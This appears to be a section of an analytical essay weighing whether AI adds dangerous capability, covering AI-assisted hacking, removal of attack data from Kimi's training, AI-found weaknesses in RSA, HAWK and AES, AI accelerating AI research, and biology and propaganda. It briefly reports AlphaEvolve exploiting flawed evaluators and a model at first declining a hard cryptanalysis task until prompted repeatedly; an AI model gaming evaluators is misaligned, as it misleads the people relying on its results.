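Recent cyberattacks show how much harm known methods can do. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports a November 24 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency had seen attacks rise markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

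The skeptic is right about the methods, but it doesn't follow that the danger is limited. If attackers make 20 times as many attempts with an old method and succeed at the same rate, they have 20 times as many victims. A defense that stops 95 percent of attempts brings the number of victims back to the original level, but only if everyone uses it.

*Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* describes a May 2026 report in which Google's security researchers said hackers had used a language model to find a previously unknown vulnerability in a widely used web administration tool. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July, says that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost all the software the company tested it on. Most such flaws are probably new instances of familiar programming mistakes, so a procedure-bound model could find them, but they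 are no less dangerous to the software's owner.

In software security, the skeptic can still argue that defenders benefit more than attackers. Defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and repairing a flaw permanently removes it, though only for users who install the repair. The surge in disclosed vulnerabilities that METR counted gives this argument some support, since people who disclose a flaw usually want it fixed.

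### Removing attack material from Kimi's training

The Chinese developer Moonshot has come close to testing premise 1 directly. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

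Removing the descriptions of attacks reduced the model's 57.5-point lead over its predecessor by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. If the model could only repeat attacks it had read about, it should have lost most of its skill. The rest of the lead presumably comes from general knowledge of programming and networks, and from training in solving problems step by step.

This is good evidence against the idea that dangerous skills are stored in a set of dangerous documents. It is much weaker evidence against premise 1, because a procedure-bound model can combine procedures, and finding a flaw to exploit it is much like finding it to fix it. Ruis and colleagues saw no sign that documents about one kind of school mathematics helped with another. Either skills carry over further in today's much larger models, or attacking software is more similar to ordinary programming than calculating slopes is to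 solving linear equations.

The filter may also have missed a lot, because a guide to preventing an attack usually has to explain how the attack works. The comparison with the predecessor is rough, since the two models surely differ in more than their training text.

The removal may have achieved more than the scores show. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. If the new failures are mostly on the hardest tasks, the filter removed the skills a capable attacker would value most. We can't rule that out from an average over all tasks. But Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4 (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), so people with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

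### Sorting fields by how fast they can test an idea

A search loop can outperform its model alone only where something can test the candidates. The table sorts six fields by how much of that testing a computer can do without people or laboratories, from most to least.

| Field | What a computer can test quickly | What is slow, costly or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI software faster | running time, and whether the output is still correct | whether the gain holds on other hardware and inputs |
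| Software security | whether an isolated copy of a program fails | whether the flaw matters in a well-defended network |
| Cryptography | whether a recovered key or factor is right | whether an attack too large to run would work |
| Inventing better ways to train AI | the score of a small trained model | large training runs, and differences due to chance |
| Biology | whether a pattern is in a database | what a molecule does in a living thing |
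| Social influence | clicks and replies | whether anyone changed their mind |

The table is about discovery, but known methods can also do harm in all six fields, so a low place in the table does not make a field safe.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) similarly calls cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, uniquely suited to autonomous AI because its goals are exact and its feedback is immediate, while other fields have ambiguous measures or slow laboratory tests. It also finds that language models on their own stall on difficult problems in cryptanalysis and need purpose-built systems around them. In this field, a limit on the model alone would therefore be a poor guide to what the whole system can do.

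### Cryptography

RSA, a common method for encryption and digital signatures, relies on it being hard to recover two large prime numbers from their product. Checking an answer takes one division, as Scientific American pointed out when someone recently factored a 260-digit number. That factoring was apparently done without AI.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, which modern systems have almost entirely replaced with longer ones. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), AI agents found the weaknesses under human guidance, in a project that included two outside cryptographers. The first weakness is that a standard protection for digital signatures helps less than experts had thought when an attacker controls much of what gets signed. The second makes it easier to factor many keys of the same length.

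The agents tested the first result in a simulation, using a key from an earlier academic study. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that they forged a signature in under four days with 391 core-years of computing (a core-year is the work of one processor core in a year). The earlier study took five months and 1,380 core-years. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and fixed the bugs themselves. Antipov attributes the gain mainly to better code and better-organized computation, rather than to a new way of breaking RSA.

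The second result is more novel but less certain. Factoring each additional key would take about one-thirtieth of the computation, but that estimate comes from a mathematical model, and nobody had implemented the method by the time of the announcement.

A known procedure also produced a factoring record in September. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips and then factored an 896-bit number in ten days. The run used about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 chips working at once.

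The security of a code depends on what it costs to break, so a code fails if an AI makes a known attack cheap enough, even if the attack contains no new idea. This work optimizes known methods and is aimed at keys that people should have retired. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, confirms that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

Anthropic's two results from July involved more invention. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that was under consideration as a US standard because it should withstand quantum computers. Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67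 million, from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. The person overseeing the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management.

The other result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. At first the model did not attempt the problem and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to look for something hard.

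Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it. The AES attack is far too large to run because it requires the encryptions of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Claude took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. This difference should worry people who count on slow verification to limit the danger. An attack practical enough to hurt anyone can also be tested by running it, so in cryptography the results that are hard to check are mostly harmless.

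Undisclosed results may be more serious. On December 2 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that they did not name the affected systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) add in *Feds* that the NSA, in its accompanying guidance, tells operators of classified systems to remove several widely used methods but does not say that anyone has broken them.

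In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) distinguishes these findings from research that Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. Outside cryptographers considered the lattice work interesting but no threat to systems in use. There are only guesses about the undisclosed findings, including one that they concern a widely used family of elliptic curves. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

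Eight large technology companies backed the call for a faster move to new standards, which suggests that the findings are more significant than the RSA results. The agencies' wording alone could cover results that modest, because some old keys are still in use.

Every published attack so far is on a cipher that is obsolete, deliberately weakened or not yet in use, so a skeptic can reasonably argue that the risk is limited. HAWK even shows the review process working, since its designers withdrew it before anyone depended on it, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). But the skeptic's argument could fail as soon as the companies publish what they found. Replacing a cipher that people already depend on is also slow. A June executive order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems.

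### AI that speeds up AI

If AI can improve AI, a barrier that holds for today's models may not hold for their successors. Cappelen and colleagues give this as their first objection to a technical plateau.

AlphaEvolve has already slightly sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Making one routine 23 percent faster cut training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the routine accounts for about 5 percent of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that, so larger savings have to come from other parts of the system. A year after the first announcement, Novikov and colleagues reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

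Speeding up software is only part of AI research. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

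METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. This is the most direct evidence that the feedback Cappelen and colleagues describe has begun. Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

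OpenAI's own figures vary more by task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users. A computer can test much of that code, so a good verifier doesn't guarantee success.

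The skeptic's best reply is that these measurements mostly cover work with clear instructions and a quick test. Owen and Bye asked two models for a better training method, a task in which testing each idea required a training run, and neither model came close to the published method. If that result is typical, progress should slow once AI has sped up the easily measured work, because people will still have to decide what to try. METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence against this view. Faster engineering also lets researchers run more experiments, so AI could speed up the search for new methods even if it proposes none itself.

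### Biology and social influence

The skeptic's position is strongest in biology, because laboratory tests are slow. FunSearch tested about a million programs, while a laboratory that tested one candidate a week would need 19 years to test a thousand. Claude agents found the enzyme system in less than a day, but its function was still unknown weeks later.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they fit what one would expect when AI makes it easier to generate ideas but not to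 run experiments.

The barrier in biology is the speed of experiments, so it would weaken if laboratories could test many more candidates at once or if simulations could replace some of the tests. The simulations would have to be very accurate, because a search would exploit any errors in them, as AlphaEvolve did with flawed evaluators. Until then, slow testing holds back both attackers and medical researchers. But slow testing doesn't limit the use of existing knowledge, so a model that helps someone carry out a dangerous procedure from the published literature adds to the risk without discovering anything.

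Social influence is harder to classify. A computer can count clicks within hours, and advertisers already use such data. Novikov and colleagues report that the advertising company WPP used AlphaEvolve to refine models that work with campaign data, and that accuracy was 10 percent higher than with WPP's manual tuning. But predicting how a campaign will perform is very different from changing what people believe, and learning whether a message changed anyone's vote can take months, if it is possible at all. A search would therefore get better at attracting clicks, which may have little to do with persuasion.

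Skeptics can reasonably doubt that a search loop will soon discover a powerful new way to manipulate people. But propagandists have always worked without a reliable measure of their success, and a model can already write familiar kinds of propaganda for millions of people very cheaply.
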